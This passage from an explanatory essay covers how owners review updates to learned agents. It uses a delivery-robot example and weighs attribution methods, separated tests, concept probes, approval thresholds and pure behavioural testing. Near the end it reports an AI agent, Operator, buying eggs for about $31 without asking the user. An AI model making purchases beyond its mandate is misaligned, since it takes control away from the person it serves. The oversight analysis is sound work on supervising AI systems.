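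Next, the owner computes attributions for both versions, using the same situations and reference data. Suppose each version avoids the street with probability 0.9 on crowded afternoons and 0.1 on empty mornings, and the two situations are equally common. On a crowded afternoon, SVERL again splits the credit equally, giving 0.2 each to the crowd and the hour in both versions. The marginal approach gives the crowd 0.4 and the hour 0 for the old version, and the crowd 0 and the hour 0.4 for the new one. Using both methods would reveal a problem that SVERL alone would miss. Neither method would identify the rule that combines the features, as the majority and proportional policies showed.

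The owner then separates features that normally occur together. An afternoon on a public holiday might provide an empty market, and a morning street fair might provide a crowded one. The results would be:

| Situation | Old version avoids the street | New version avoids the street |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded afternoon | 90% | 90% |
| Empty afternoon | 10% | 90% |
| Crowded morning | 90% | 10% |
| Empty morning | 10% | 10% |

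A few trials of each would reveal such a large difference, but the owner first has to suspect that these two features need separating. Ten features form 45 pairs, and some problems appear only with particular combinations of three or more features.

The fourth step is to intervene on known concepts inside the network. The owner trains a probe for "crowded street" on each version and uses it to strengthen that concept on a morning when the street is empty, with random changes as a control. The old version should start to avoid the street, while the new one should hardly react. A weak reaction could also mean that the probe fits the new network badly, so the owner first has to check how accurately it detects crowds. This step can't find abstractions nobody has thought of, which would require something like a sparse dictionary.

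Finally, the owner needs to set a threshold for renewed approval before anyone sees the results. The owner could require a new review if the versions choose differently in more than 4% of the fixed situations, or if their probabilities differ by more than 20 percentage points in any separated test. These limits can be based partly on how much neighbouring checkpoints differ, and how much repeated runs of one version differ. In the example, the versions agree on the recorded situations but differ by 80 points in two of the separated tests, so the update needs approval.

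Small changes can add up without any single update exceeding the threshold. Ten updates that each change 3% of choices would all stay under the 4% limit, yet together they could change up to 30%. To catch this, the owner should compare each update with the last version that people reviewed in full, as well as with its predecessor. A percentage also counts all changes equally. A single new failure to brake for a pedestrian matters more than forty changes in choice of street, so some tests should allow no failures.

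Once an update crosses the threshold, a person has to judge it. This one is easy to judge, because a robot that goes by the clock will drive into a crowd at a morning street fair. If the review had found only an unnamed internal quantity that now affects many choices, the owner might have to restrict the robot to situations the tests covered, or keep the old version.

This review happens before release, so it can't stop a robot that is already causing harm. It also has to be repeated when the agent's memory or skill bank changes. Tallam recommends reviewing an agent as often as its deepest changing layer changes, which could mean daily checks for an agent that writes new notes every day. At that rate, an owner would probably have to automate the first steps and call in a person only when a result crosses the threshold.

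### Whether testing behaviour is enough

A simpler view is that overseers should test what an agent does and ignore how it decides, because its actions are what help or harm people. If two versions act identically in every situation they could meet, it makes no practical difference that one uses the clock and the other counts people. Behavioural tests also work without access to the network and avoid the choice of reference data that makes attributions hard to interpret. Even Tallam, who worries about hidden changes, recommends regular behavioural tests for the layers that people can't inspect.

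This view is convincing when testers can cover every situation. The sepsis simulation had only 716 states, so Gross could compute exactly how the policy would perform. Most agents face far more situations. Thirty yes-or-no features produce over a billion, and 1,000 tests would cover about one in a million of them. Testers therefore have to choose which situations to test, and knowing what the agent's decisions depend on helps them choose. In the market example, a rise in the hour's importance from 0 to 0.4 is a good reason to test an empty market in the afternoon.

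A supporter of behavioural testing could reply that a careful tester would have varied the crowd and the hour anyway. Attributions can also mislead, and studying them takes time away from testing. These are reasonable objections to treating attributions as proof, but much weaker objections to using them to choose what to test. The separated tests in the review are themselves behavioural tests. Looking inside the network is most useful for situations too rare or too dangerous to stage, provided that interventions confirm what the inspection suggests.

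Wang and colleagues raise a problem for both sides: tests of a model alone leave out the people around it. They propose keeping the model and the task fixed, varying how much the agent may do between a person's checks, and asking whether that person could have seen, stopped and undone a failure. In one incident they describe, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 without asking him. If the agent had only been able to report its findings, he would have received a list of prices.
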